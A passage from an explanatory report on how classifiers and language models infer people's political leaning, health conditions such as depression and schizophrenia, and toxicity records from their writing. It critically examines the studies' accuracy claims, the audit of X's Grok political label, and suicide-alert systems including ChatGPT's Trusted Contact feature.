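Classifiers tended to infer political leaning better from texts on a subject if those texts resembled political texts or if many of the same people also discussed politics. On Debate.org, the correlation between the F1 score for a subject and its user overlap with politics was 0.63. Lee and colleagues could not fully separate these two explanations, because politically active people also use political language when discussing other subjects. They attribute the stronger results for entertainment on Reddit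 partly to newer data and the growing politicisation of everyday culture.

### How non-political was it?

The figure of 0.799 probably overstates how much non-political comments reveal about political leaning, because some of the comments counted as non-political came from political forums. GPT-4o had classified r/MarchAgainstNazis as society, r/climateskeptics as science and r/Jordan_Peterson_Memes as humour.

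Lee and colleagues checked for this problem by training another classifier to remove texts that looked political and repeating the test on half of the users. On the remaining Reddit texts, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.722 and Llama's was 0.745. Some political texts probably got through the filter, since its macro F1 on Reddit was only 0.673.

A further test compared GPT-4o with older classifiers, using a fifth of the data at a time. GPT-4o scored 0.689 on non-political Reddit texts, down from 0.799 with the same voting method, perhaps because each user had fewer texts in each part. The best older classifier scored 0.619 with a plain majority vote. GPT-4o scored 0.642 with that simpler vote, so most of its lead came from using confidence ratings.

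The researchers did not weight the older classifiers' votes, reasoning that those classifiers produce no confidence scores. But one of them, logistic regression, returns a probability for every text, which could have served as one. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement requires a large language model.

The choice of users is a bigger limitation. Everyone in the study had either declared a party or earned approval in a partisan forum, and the models had to choose between two parties. Suppose an online forum has 300 Democrats, 300 Republicans and 400 people who support neither party. A program that always answers "Democrat" or "Republican", and matches GPT-4o's accuracy of about 80 percent on partisans, would label about 480 people correctly and 520 incorrectly.

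The Reddit labels are also only proxies, since a popular commenter in r/Conservative might be a libertarian, a Canadian or a sixteen-year-old.

Both models date from 2024, and their developers have since released more capable ones, which might pick up signals that GPT-4o missed. But no model can detect a preference that someone does not have, or one that their posts give no evidence of.

### Partisans and ordinary users

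Cohen and Ruths showed in 2013 how much accuracy depends on whom researchers test. Several teams, including one that included Ruths, had reported accuracies above 90 percent for Twitter users, but Cohen and Ruths noticed that these users were mostly politicians and people who stated their party in their profiles. They therefore assembled three groups of Americans and trained and tested the same kind of classifier on each, using up to 1,000 recent tweets per person.

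| Group | Users | Source of the label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 397 | Official websites | 91% |
| Declared partisans | 1,837 | Their own profiles | 84% |
| Undeclared users who discussed politics | 262 | Majority of five paid readers | 68% |

The article's abstract puts the lowest figure at "barely 65%". Both figures are less impressive than they look, because a program that always answered "Democrat" would have been right for 60 percent of the 262 undeclared users, 157 of whom were Democrats.

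Even these users were more political than most. The researchers started with 10,000 Americans who named no party in their profiles. They looked for those who had used political hashtags shared by both parties, to avoid favouring users who were easy to classify, and showed up to ten of each person's political tweets to the paid readers. Only about 3 percent of the original 10,000 ended up with a label, which the researchers took as a rough sign of how few people discussed politics on Twitter.

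Accuracy fell because the two parties' supporters wrote more alike in the less political groups. Cohen and Ruths used a statistical model to identify the topics each party's supporters wrote about and measured how much the topics overlapped. The overlap was 37 percent among politicians, 48 percent among declared partisans and 61 percent among undeclared users. The hashtag #obamacare ranked fifth by frequency among politicians and 4,113th among undeclared users.

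When Cohen and Ruths trained classifiers on one group and tested them on another, accuracy was only 54 to 72 percent. This is a problem because politicians are the easiest people to label but among the least typical.

Volkova and colleagues supported the warning a year later when they found a similar gap. Their word-count model did much better on followers of one party's candidates than on less politically active users. Lee and colleagues' results need not contradict this, because they studied non-political writing by committed partisans, while Cohen and Ruths studied people who discussed politics without declaring a side. Someone who profiles an entire forum will mostly encounter non-political writing by people who are not committed partisans, and neither study measured accuracy on that combination.

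Lee and colleagues confirmed that non-political habits correlate with party. Cohen and Ruths had suggested this earlier, with the hypothetical example of Democrats talking about sports more than Republicans do, but could not test it because they saw no practical way to get reliable labels for people who never mentioned politics.

Alizadeh and colleagues took such labels from a 2018 survey in which the owners of 1,384 active X accounts had reported their politics. Most survey participants lived outside the United States. The researchers sorted the account owners into strong liberals, strong conservatives and everyone in between. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, only the account names, so the models had to look up the posts on the web.

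With the best-performing instructions, GPT-4o inferred political leaning correctly for 59 percent of the users and o3 for 42 percent. Both models were less accurate on political leaning than on age, gender or social class, and GPT-4o did significantly worse on conservatives than on others. Random guessing among the three groups would be right a third of the time, but always answering "moderate" might have done as well as GPT-4o, because the middle group combined three of the survey's five possible answers.

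This test also doesn't separate a model's ability to find posts from its ability to interpret them. When Alizadeh and colleagues replaced the account name with a link to the same profile, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 59 to 34 percent. In their experiment with fictional accounts, the models were about as accurate on accounts that X had suspended, which showed only a name and a picture, as on accounts that remained open. A model that received the posts directly might do better, so the 59 percent is weak evidence about what ordinary people's writing reveals. It is still far below the accuracies that researchers report for politicians.

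### More than two parties

Classifying people as Democrat or Republican makes little sense in most countries, and it fits many Americans badly too. According to *Beyond Binary Labels* (Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues, 2017), automatic prediction had until then succeeded only in telling publicly declared American liberals from publicly declared conservatives. The paper replaced the two categories with a seven-point scale.

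Researchers in multi-party countries also have less data. *Affective Polarization Amongst Swedish Politicians* (2025) describes an attempt to adapt a standard American method that places legislators on a scale based on their votes. The method assumes clearly separated political blocs, so it did not suit Sweden. OpenAI's GPT models could classify Swedish political posts without voting records, and the results agreed with experts' assessments.

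*Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts* (Schneider, Steuber et al., 2026) describes classifiers built for six German parties. Part of the training data came from parliamentary records, in which stenographers note which parties applaud or heckle a speech. The rest came from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official online voter guide that lists each party's position on dozens of policy statements. For any text, a classifier returns six numbers between 0 and 1, one for each party's likely agreement with the text.

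To convert these numbers into a single position, Schneider and colleagues arranged the parties on a semicircle. They put the Left Party at −90 degrees, the economically liberal FDP at 0 and the far-right AfD at 90. They placed the other parties by how often their Wahl-O-Mat answers differed from those of two of these reference parties. The Greens, for example, disagreed with the Left Party much less than with the FDP, so they ended up at −65 degrees. The position of a text is then

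score = atan2(Σ pᵢ sin θᵢ, Σ pᵢ cos θᵢ) / 90°

where pᵢ is the classifier's number for party i, θᵢ is that party's angle, and atan2 returns the angle of the combined arrow in degrees. A score of −1 is the far left and 1 the far right. One example was a sentence in favour of good daycare, all-day schools and flexible working. The classifier's highest numbers were 0.45 for the FDP, 0.28 for the Greens and 0.27 for the Social Democrats, and the text's score was −0.33, moderately left of centre.

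A single scale loses some information. If the Left Party and the AfD both supported a statement and the other parties opposed it, the arrows for those two parties would point in opposite directions and cancel out. The score would then depend on the small numbers for the remaining parties, so a position popular at both extremes could look centrist.

Schneider and colleagues tested their three best classifiers on 535,200 political tweets by 597 members of the German parliament, with the same number of tweets from each party. Accuracy was between 50 and 65 percent for short tweets, more than 80 percent for tweets of at least 50 words and up to 86.4 percent for those of 100 words or more. Random guessing among the six parties would be right about 17 percent of the time. Classifiers can therefore tell six parties apart fairly well when politicians write at length about politics. However, Cohen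 and Ruths also found politicians the easiest group to classify, and a short everyday complaint from an ordinary user gives a classifier much less information.

### A political label in X's code

At least one large social network, X, has written software to attach political labels to posts. X has published much of the code that selects posts for its users' feeds, and released a major update in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited that version, which has about 615,000 lines, by starting with the code that assembles a user's feed and tracing each decision back to the data and models behind it.

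They found a component that can add 13 annotations to each post it processes, using the output of X's language model, Grok. Most concern things like spam, violence, quality and topic, but one is the post's political inclination, with values that include left, right and neutral. The component is off by default, but X can switch it on in its live systems.

According to a comment in the code, the political label is "used only for metrics tracking" and "does not affect the recommendations". Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, ranking adjustment or input to the ranking model in the release that uses the label. The audit cites no explanation of the label from X beyond the comments in the code.

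However, the metrics can also become data about individual users. Each time someone loads the feed, the system can count the left, right and neutral posts it served and log the counts with that person's user ID. A separate setting controls this logging and is also off by default. The code can also save the full annotations, including the political label, in a temporary store for each viewer.

Suppose Dana opens an X account and never posts. If both settings were on, one visit might add 20 left-leaning, 5 right-leaning and 10 neutral posts to the log under Dana's ID. These counts would be weak evidence of how Dana votes, because X chooses the posts and some people enjoy reading their opponents. Over hundreds of visits, the log could still suggest which political content Dana tends to engage with.

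Anyone with access to the stored labels could also average those on one person's posts to predict that person's political leaning. Nothing in the audit suggests that X does this, but Bekavac and Mayer consider even labelling identifiable people's posts close to processing the political data that European law specially protects.

Outsiders cannot tell from the code whether X has ever switched on the political label, because the release omits the live settings. It also omits Grok's instructions and the full definitions of the labels, so outsiders cannot tell whether Grok judges a German post by German or American standards, or how often it is wrong. Services outside the release might read the logs, so it is unclear from the audit whether the counts are used for advertising, profiling or training other models. Bekavac and Mayer object that X infers and records the political slant of people's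 feeds without informing them, but their evidence does not establish that it does, since both settings are off by default and they could not observe the live system.

The audit did not cover the rewritten version of its recommendation code that X published in January 2026, so the label may have changed or disappeared since. Bekavac and Mayer list what researchers would need from X to find out how it used the label: the live settings, Grok's instructions and definitions with accuracy figures for each label, a sample of stored annotations, and the names of the systems that read the logs.

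## Inferring health conditions

Health classifiers perform several different tasks. The simplest is detecting whether a text is about an illness. A classifier that searches for posts about diabetes should return "my sister has diabetes", although the post isn't about the writer's own health. Other classifiers estimate how severe a person's symptoms are. Researchers usually check these estimates against a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, on which people report how often nine problems, including low mood and poor sleep, have bothered them over the past two weeks. The most ambitious task is predicting a diagnosis, which researchers can check against a medical record or a clinical interview.

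Researchers often use "detecting depression" to describe predicting a questionnaire score, a diagnosis or the forum a post came from, but these can differ for the same person. After a bad fortnight, someone might score high on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, without having a depressive disorder. A patient whose treatment is working may have the diagnosis but hardly any symptoms. A classifier trained to recognise posts from an anxiety forum, like those Huynh and Pham tested, might flag a calm parent who went there to ask about a child.

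### Depression in hospital records

Early studies of depression on social media relied on questionnaires or on what users said about their own diagnoses. *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018) used hospital records instead. The researchers asked patients at the emergency department of an American city hospital to share their records and their past Facebook posts. Of those who agreed, 114 had a recorded diagnosis of depression. For each of them, the researchers randomly chose five patients without one. This gave them 683 people, about one in six of whom had depression, a share they considered realistic for the wider population.

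The researchers used only what each depressed patient had posted before the first recorded diagnosis, and applied the same cut-off date to that patient's five controls. Without this cut-off, the model could have learned from posts about antidepressants and therapy. The researchers sorted the patients' vocabulary into 200 topics, or clusters of words that tend to occur together, and fitted the model to how often each person used each topic, word and two-word phrase.

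The model's AUC was 0.69. Demographic characteristics alone gave 0.57, and adding them to the language model did not improve it.

Eichstaedt and colleagues conclude that their Facebook model is about as accurate as depression screening questionnaires, but this comparison is weaker than it sounds. The questionnaire figures come from a separate study of 1,551 elderly adults and measure how well questionnaires agree with diagnoses in insurance claims. Doctors miss many cases of depression, so when a questionnaire or the Facebook model correctly identifies an undiagnosed patient, the result is counted as an error. Two methods can therefore agree equally well with incomplete records even if one is much better at finding depressed people.

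Recent posts were the most informative. For 307 users who had written enough, the researchers made separate predictions from several six-month periods. Posts from the six months before the diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.72, while posts from nine to three months before it gave only 0.62. The researchers therefore suggest that prediction may be possible three months ahead. However, they used the date when this hospital system first recorded depression. Some patients may already have been ill for years or been diagnosed by another doctor, in which case the model detected an existing illness rather than predicting a future one.

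### Pronouns, symptoms and posting times

A classifier can also use subtler clues than the name of a condition. In Eichstaedt and colleagues' study, patients who were later diagnosed with depression used "I", "me" and "my" more than the other patients did, which may reflect a preoccupation with themselves. They also wrote more about tears, missing someone, things they hated and headaches.

The topic most closely associated with depression was "hospital, pain, surgery". People with depression visit emergency departments more often than others, so the model may partly have identified frequent patients. This topic would be little help in finding someone who is depressed but physically well.

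Each signal is weak by itself. Eichstaedt and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the correlation between depression and the use of "I" and "me" was 0.13, so these pronouns account for less than 2 percent of the variation in depression between people. Only seven of the 200 topics had a statistically significant link to depression after the researchers corrected for the number of topics tested.

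Posting times were even less predictive. Earlier research had found that depressed Twitter users were more active at night, but among these patients the times and days of posting gave an AUC of only 0.54. In Dana's post "Awake at four again", the words about sleep are better evidence than the time of posting.

A change in someone's writing may be a better sign of illness than their usual style, because some people always write gloomily. *Variability in Language used on Social Media prior to Hospital Visits* compared Facebook posts from the months before hospital visits with posts from other months. A model distinguished the months before emergency visits with an AUC of 0.64 and those before inpatient admissions with an AUC of 0.70. Anxious and depressed language increased in the month before a visit. The researchers also read the posts and found that people often described symptoms that matched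 their eventual diagnosis, so some of the prediction came from explicit statements that a reader would notice.

Researchers continue to propose new markers. *Semantic Agency Patterns Signal Depressive Experiences* links low mood after childbirth to language that expresses less agency, the sense of acting rather than being acted upon. But a marker that works in one kind of writing may not work in another. *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* gave adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety eight writing tasks and found no linguistic feature that consistently tracked either condition. Five features were linked to depressive symptoms, but only in three of the tasks, and they differed from task to task. Since all the participants had symptoms, they probably differed less from each other than ill people do from healthy people, which makes any marker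 harder to find. Even so, the trial gives reason to doubt that a program trained on Facebook posts could detect depression in work emails.

### Pregnancy, diabetes and alcohol

Merchant and colleagues extended the method from depression to 21 categories of medical condition. Their 999 patients came from the same health system and had written about 20 million words on Facebook. For each category, they built one model from the posts, one from age, sex and race, and one from both.

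All 21 categories were predictable from the posts to some degree. The posts predicted ten of them better than demographics did, and for 18 the combined model beat demographics alone. The conditions with the largest gains included the following:

| Condition | Patients with it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy (women only) | 323 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes | 49 | 0.74 |
| Anxiety | 122 | 0.66 |
| Depression | 149 | 0.64 |
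| Psychoses | 73 | 0.58 |

The abstract of the article names psychoses among the conditions that Facebook language predicted particularly well, although 0.58 is not much better than guessing.

Merchant and colleagues used each patient's entire timeline and did not remove posts about health, so their pregnancy model could have learned from announcements, captions on baby photographs or complaints about a toddler. Its result therefore does not mean that it could detect a pregnancy before a woman announced it, as Target reportedly did from shopping records. Unlike Eichstaedt and colleagues, they did not limit the posts to those written before the diagnosis, so none of the 21 results is a forecast.

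A more surprising topic, containing "god", "family" and "pray", predicted diabetes. The quarter of patients who used it most often were 15 times as likely to have diabetes as the quarter who used it least, and it remained predictive after the researchers controlled for age, sex and race. But only 49 patients had diabetes, so the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about three to infinity. The researchers suggest that the link may be specific to their patients, 71 percent of whom were Black and 76 percent female.

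The topic "drink, drunk, bottle" was associated with alcohol abuse, which only 34 patients had on record. The main marker of drug abuse was hostile language, including expletives and words such as "dumb", and similar language was also associated with psychoses. A company that applied these associations to a public forum could wrongly flag people as drug users because their posts were hostile.

Some models predict a person's risk of developing a disease rather than whether they have it. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Using Social Media Data* used Facebook posts to estimate patients' ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. It treated a standard risk score in each patient's medical record as the correct answer. That score is itself a forecast, and the study did not track who later fell ill. Such an estimate can look like medical information about someone who is healthy and may remain so.

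### Language models that conduct interviews

Much of the later work on mental health comes from shared tasks, in which organisers give many research teams the same problem and compare their solutions. One series, CLPsych, grew out of research that treated depression and post-traumatic stress disorder on Twitter as a classification problem, according to *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026). In a later round, teams assessed suicide risk. Another series, eRisk, emphasises early detection and has covered depression, self-harm, eating disorders and gambling.

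In 2025 eRisk moved from isolated posts to conversations. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (2025) describes two new tasks. In the first, programs read group discussions in sequence and decided whether a participant was depressed. The context helps because a post like "same here" means nothing without the message before it. In the second, the teams' programs chatted with characters simulated by language models and estimated how depressed each character was. The organisers had assigned each character a level on the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire.

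The SINAI team submitted three automatic interviewers for this second task. The most accurate used an empathetic tone and disclosed nothing about itself. The 2026 round again included conversations and added attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. One entry, *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026), used several language-model agents guided by a structured algorithm.

These interviews may threaten privacy more than the classifiers in the Facebook studies, because a chatbot can keep asking questions until it has enough evidence, while a classifier can use only what people have already written. Someone who never posts about their mood might answer a friendly question about how they have been sleeping. The interviewers' accuracy on simulated characters may not carry over to actual patients. Each character has a known score and is instructed to behave accordingly, but people with depression may hide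 it, joke about it or not recognise it.

Models that screen for depression often get excellent results on recorded interviews. The review *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* lists ten studies, and the AUCs it lists range from 0.85 to 0.99. Only four of the ten tested a model on data from a different source than its training data, and the study with an AUC of 0.99 was not one of them. Nearly all the material was speech or text that participants had produced for a study, often in answer to questions about their lives. Depression is harder to estimate from Facebook posts. In earlier research cited in *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, estimates based on the statuses of 1,000 people had a correlation of 0.39 with their actual levels of depression. The article's approach is to ask people to describe their state of mind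 in words, which also gives them a chance to refuse, and to score the answers with a language model.

### Self-declared diagnoses and real patients

Most studies of mental health on social media rely on proxy labels, such as an announced diagnosis or an interest in a support group. *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) tested whether classifiers trained on such labels would recognise people whom clinicians had diagnosed with schizophrenia.

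Researchers trained three classifiers on Twitter users. The first used 861 followers of a schizophrenia support organisation, and the second used 412 people who had tweeted that they had been diagnosed with schizophrenia. For the third, two psychiatrists read the announcements together with the surrounding tweets and kept 153 people whose statements seemed genuine. The training data for each classifier also included ordinary Twitter users for comparison. A fourth classifier was trained on Facebook or Twitter archives donated by patients and healthy volunteers.

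The researchers first tested each classifier on people chosen the same way as its training examples. They then tested all four on 20 patients and nine healthy volunteers whose data had not been used to train any of the classifiers.

| Training examples | AUC on similar people | AUC in the final test | Patients found, of 20 | Healthy people flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of a support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
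| People who announced a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Announcements that psychiatrists accepted | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnosed patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The classifier that scored best in the first test scored worst in the second, with an AUC of 0.20, which is worse than guessing. People who follow a support organisation include carers, charities and professionals, so the classifier seems to have learned to recognise people who discuss mental health. It gave high weights to "mental health", "illness" and "stigma", and flagged a healthy volunteer who had written about taking a "mental screenshot" of some notes. It also treated swearing as a sign of health, and so missed a patient who swore a lot.

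The classifier based on the psychiatrists' selection made different mistakes. It flagged a healthy volunteer who often used words like "creepy" and "hell", and missed a patient who wrote mainly about travel and hobbies. No choice of training data would help much with the patient, whose posts contained hardly any sign of the illness.

The test was small, and it may exaggerate the failure. Of the 29 people, 20 were patients, so a program that called everyone schizophrenic would have been right 20 times. The classifier trained on patients was right 22 times. The first three classifiers had learned from Twitter, but 99 percent of the posts in the patient data came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues argue that the language on the two sites was equivalent because the patients' posts scored 0.98 on a measure of word similarity, where 1 means identical. But a similar measure also gave 0.98 when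 comparing self-declared patients on Twitter with the real patients, and the classifier trained on the self-declared patients still failed on the real ones. A score of 0.98 therefore does not guarantee that a classifier will work on both sets of posts, and part of the failure may be due to the change of website.

Better data can avoid some of these problems. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* used Facebook archives from people with clinically confirmed diagnoses and compared the dates of their posts with their hospital records. Its algorithms could distinguish people with schizophrenia or mood disorders from healthy volunteers more than a year before their first psychiatric admission. The differences included the use of swear words and words about anger and perception.

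Even a truthful announcement can go out of date. Harrigian and Dredze (2022) examined recent posts by people who had disclosed a depression diagnosis more than five years earlier, and pointed out that such people may since have recovered. If they have, a classifier trained to treat them as depressed is learning from the posts of healthy people.

### Different markers for Black and White users

Frequent use of "I" is among the best-established signs of depression in language, but it may not apply to everyone. For *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) recruited 868 Americans who completed the PHQ-9 and shared their Facebook posts. Half were Black and half White, with the two groups matched by age and gender.

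The more depressed White participants were, the more they used "I". Black participants used "I" more overall, but their use did not increase with depression. When depressed, White participants also wrote more about five topics that expressed negative emotions, including worthlessness and despair, but Black participants did not.

The researchers then trained one model on each group's posts and tested both models on both groups. The figures are correlations between predicted and actual depression scores:

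| | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Trained on Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A model trained only on Black participants did no better for them, so a lack of Black people in the training data, a common explanation for such gaps, does not seem to explain this one. Even the best correlation, 0.39, accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in depression scores, and a correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2 percent.

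Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in the language of Black people, or may show in ways they did not measure, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replied that the reason may be the use of Facebook posts, since people who expect prejudice have good reason to keep their distress out of public posts and may express it in private messages or therapy. De Freitas also notes that Black Americans vary greatly in income, education and family life.

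*Large language models for depression prediction* (Wang, 2024) criticises the models used by Rai and colleagues, who produced embeddings with BERT, an older language model, without fine-tuning it for the task. Wang expects fine-tuning or a larger model to do better. Wang also finds it suspicious that the model trained on Black participants worked better on White ones, since models normally do best on the kind of data they learned from, and objects that Rai and colleagues' article omits details such as test set sizes. However, even a poorly trained model could do better on White participants if their posts contain stronger signs of depression.

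Neither reply includes a new experiment, so the dispute remains open. Merchant and colleagues' results complicate it further, because their patients were mostly Black and their model still achieved an overall AUC of 0.64 for depression. The AUC for Black patients alone could be lower.

Newer models may narrow the gap, but it is not obvious what a fair result would be. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) cites evidence that depression is more common among women than men and more severe among Black and Hispanic people than among White people. If so, a program that flagged each group equally often would miss more of the people who need help in some groups than in others. Operators need to know how often the program is wrong in each group, and measuring that requires reliable diagnoses for every group.

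### Suicide alerts on social media

Suicide prevention is the strongest argument for scanning people's posts for signs of illness. A person in danger may write at night, when no friend is awake, and a program can flag the post within seconds. The harm from a false alarm seems small compared with saving a life, but it depends on what the alarm triggers and whether the person agreed to it.

In October 2014, Samaritans, a British charity that runs a crisis helpline, launched a free service for Twitter called Samaritans Radar. Anyone could sign up, and the service then scanned the tweets of every account they followed and emailed them when it found phrases associated with distress. The charity argued that the tweets were public and that friends might otherwise overlook them. But the people whose tweets it scanned had not signed up and did not know who was receiving alerts about them. A stalker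 could use the alerts to learn when someone was vulnerable. Samaritans suspended the service within two weeks, after many complaints, including some from people with mental health problems whom it was supposed to help.

The service ended before anyone could establish whether it had helped. Because it matched phrases, it would also have produced many false alarms, as people use despairing phrases to complain about minor things such as football results and Monday mornings.

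Before 2017, Facebook already let users report worrying posts by their friends. Merchant and colleagues describe how it then offered the friend help without revealing who had reported them. In 2017 it began using a classifier to look for such posts without waiting for a report. Human reviewers read the posts it found and could ask the emergency services to check on someone.

Facebook has publicised how many of these checks its system led to, but we cannot tell from these counts how many people were in danger, how many the classifier missed, or whether the visits did any good. An unexpected police visit can frighten or even endanger someone in distress. Users may also stop writing sad posts if they know that one could lead to such a visit. Eichstaedt and colleagues raised this problem for health monitoring in general, warning that people may change what they write once they know how others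 might use it. Without those posts, the classifier would have no evidence to use, and users would lose a way of asking friends for support.

### Signs of crisis in ChatGPT conversations

People tell chatbots things that they would not post on Facebook, so chatbot companies get much more direct evidence of illness. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the first detailed account of how often such evidence appears. It estimated that in a given week, 0.15 percent of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) calculated from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT.

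These percentages are based on conversations that a detection system flagged, so they depend on how often it is wrong. If the system wrongly flagged 0.10 percent of users, those false alarms would make up most of the reported 0.15 percent. OpenAI writes that small differences in measurement can greatly change the figures, and that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. It did not publish the rate of false positives or of missed cases.

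The figures OpenAI did publish measure ChatGPT's replies. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model behaved as the company wanted 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI also estimated that undesirable replies on the subject had fallen by 65 percent in actual use. Clinicians who rated replies about mental health agreed with one another in 71 to 77 percent of cases, so the right reply is sometimes in doubt. These results suggest that ChatGPT responds better once the danger is apparent, but they do not show how often it fails to detect someone at risk or whether its users come to less harm.

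Such systems are probably weakest at recognising indirect hints. De Freitas reports that, in earlier research, many apps responded more appropriately to explicit statements about self-harm than to vague ones about suffering. OpenAI has since said that ChatGPT can also recognise warning signs that build up gradually. To do this, it would have to combine weak evidence from many messages, as a user-level classifier does.

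The largest change since October 2025 is that ChatGPT can now alert someone else when a user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in May that adults could nominate a friend, relative or carer to receive these alerts. In the procedure IT Brief UK describes, the nominated person has a week to accept the invitation. If ChatGPT detects a serious risk, it tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them directly. Trained reviewers then assess the case, and only they can approve an alert. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. The alert contains limited information.

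Trusted Contact avoids the worst fault of Samaritans Radar because the people whose words the software analyzes sign up themselves and choose who receives the alerts. Human review should also prevent some false alarms, but it reduces privacy because strangers have to assess a conversation the user may have thought was confidential. The feature can alert a friend only if the user set it up before the crisis.

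Few ChatGPT users may know about its Trusted Contact feature. In September 2026, an NPR reporter who used ChatGPT had never received a notice about it, and neither had several other users the reporter asked. A colleague who opened a new account did not see one either. When she asked the chatbot about the feature by voice, it said she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature does not yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT may suggest it to users who type about suicidal thoughts. The company said adoption was good but gave no numbers.

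Suicide prevention experts gave NPR mixed opinions on letting users name someone for a chatbot to contact. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a prevention charity, said people in its support groups had asked for this kind of option, to set up while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who directs a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. These people may be the least willing to name a contact.

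## Scoring toxicity, and the records it leaves on users

Developers built toxicity classifiers to sort comments, but a website that stores the scores next to usernames has a record of each commenter. How much that record reveals about a person depends first on what the scores measure.

### What a toxicity score measures

A comment is toxic under Perspective's public definition if it is rude and also likely to make someone leave the discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the people who labelled the training data could mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. Dana's "Total boomer" might be rude enough to count under their rule, although it is unlikely to make anyone leave a forum. The model therefore learned a broader category than the one Jigsaw describes to its users.

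Jigsaw intended Perspective's score to reflect how many readers would object, so a petty insult that nearly everyone finds rude could score higher than a veiled death threat that only half of readers understand. Perspective scores each text without information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before it, so "You idiot" gets the same score between old friends as between strangers. It processes only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from Jigsaw's documentation, so an insult at the end of a long comment doesn't affect the score. Other researchers, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, found that Perspective labels some replies to hate speech as hateful and misses hatred that readers need background knowledge to recognise. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 against human judgements of political incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. Incivility is not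 quite what Jigsaw designed Perspective to detect, but many researchers have used it for that purpose.

The same comment can also get a different score in a different year, because Jigsaw has retrained the model without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored a set of prompts widely used to test language models, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number of prompts rated toxic fell by 49 percent, though the text was the same. A forum could not fairly compare two members if it had scored one's posts before such an update and the other's after it.

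### What replaces Perspective

Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw attributes the closure to progress in AI, which it says has reduced demand for a separate toxicity tool. It will not help users move to another service.

Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so its scores reflect much the same definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. OpenAI's free moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, but the model name that developers use always refers to the latest version, so its scores, too, can change without notice. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are language models that anyone can download, and they apply a written policy that the operator supplies. This makes the definition explicit, but two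 forums with different policies can label the same comment differently.

Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to take into account the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, which should reduce errors. A gay man who uses an old slur for himself and his friends is not attacking anyone, but a program needs information about him to tell his use from an attack. The researchers acknowledge that such a tool would hold more personal data about both writers and targets. Fairer scores may therefore require the operator to record a person's sexuality or ethnicity, which many users would rather not share with a moderation system.

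Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 research datasets, so that others can still study the tool after the service ends. They released record identifiers instead of the texts, which limits the exposure of the people who wrote them, although some identifiers may still lead to online posts.

### From scored comments to a user's record

A forum can create a toxicity record for its members years after they wrote their posts. A Perspective plugin for Discourse, a widely used forum program, can warn people before they submit a comment. One setting also scores existing posts and stores each score with its post, and another extends the checks to private categories. If Dana's forum switched both on, the plugin would score remarks that Dana made to a closed group a decade ago, and Dana would not see the scores.

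The company that scores a comment may also keep a copy. According to Google's technical description of Perspective, forum operators can set an option called "doNotStore", which deletes each comment after the score is returned. Without it, operators have no guarantee that comments are deleted, and commenters have no way of knowing whether the option was set.

To describe a person, the operator has to reduce many scores to one figure, and the choice of figure can reverse how users rank. Suppose the word-counting program gives Dana's printer post 0.69 and her other nine posts 0.08 each, while another member, Sam, writes ten sneering replies that score 0.40 each. Dana ranks as more toxic than Sam by highest score but less toxic by average, at 0.14 to Sam's 0.40.

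| | Dana | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Posts above 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Highest score | 0.69 | 0.40 |

Sam has the worse average, but only Dana has a strike, and neither figure shows that Dana was angry at a printer. Moderators can use the average if they are worried about constant low-level hostility, or the strike count if they are worried about single serious attacks.

Strike counts also depend on how much someone writes. If a program wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless comments, a person who posts 1,000 of them can expect ten strikes, while a person who posts 20 will probably have none. Dividing by the number of posts corrects for this, but it can make a newcomer with one flag in two posts look worse than almost anyone else on the site. Some platforms let strikes expire. YouTube's policy, for example, is to close a channel after three strikes within 90 days. Reputation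 scores combine strike counts with other information, such as complaints from readers or the age of an account, which makes it harder for users to work out what lowered their score.

### Predicting abuse from early posts

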